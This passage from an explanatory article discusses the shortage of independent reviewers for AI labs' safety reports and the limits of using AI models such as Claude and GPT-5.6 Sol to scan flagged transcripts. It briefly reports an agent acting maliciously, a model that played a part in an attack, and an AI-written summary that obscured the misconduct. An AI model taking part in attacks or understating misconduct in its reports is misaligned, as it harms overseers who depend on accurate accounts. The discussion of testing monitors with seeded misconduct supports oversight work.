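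The shortage of reviewers may be harder to solve. Within a few months, METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, investigated OpenAI's incident, agreed to spend at least eight weeks on Anthropic's incidents and planned a review of AISI's. If METR overlooks some kind of danger, all three organizations could miss it, much as Irregular's mistake affected two developers. Experts also move between the organizations involved, so strict independence rules would exclude some of the people who know most. Contributors to the Carnegie report, for example, now work at Anthropic, at OpenAI and at the California office that receives companies' risk summaries.

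AI can do part of the reading, but it isn't an independent reviewer. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Anthropic also used Claude to check the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of its large scan. OpenAI's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. One AI-written summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. Reviewers could use a different company's model, or add transcripts they know contain misconduct and count how many the model catches.
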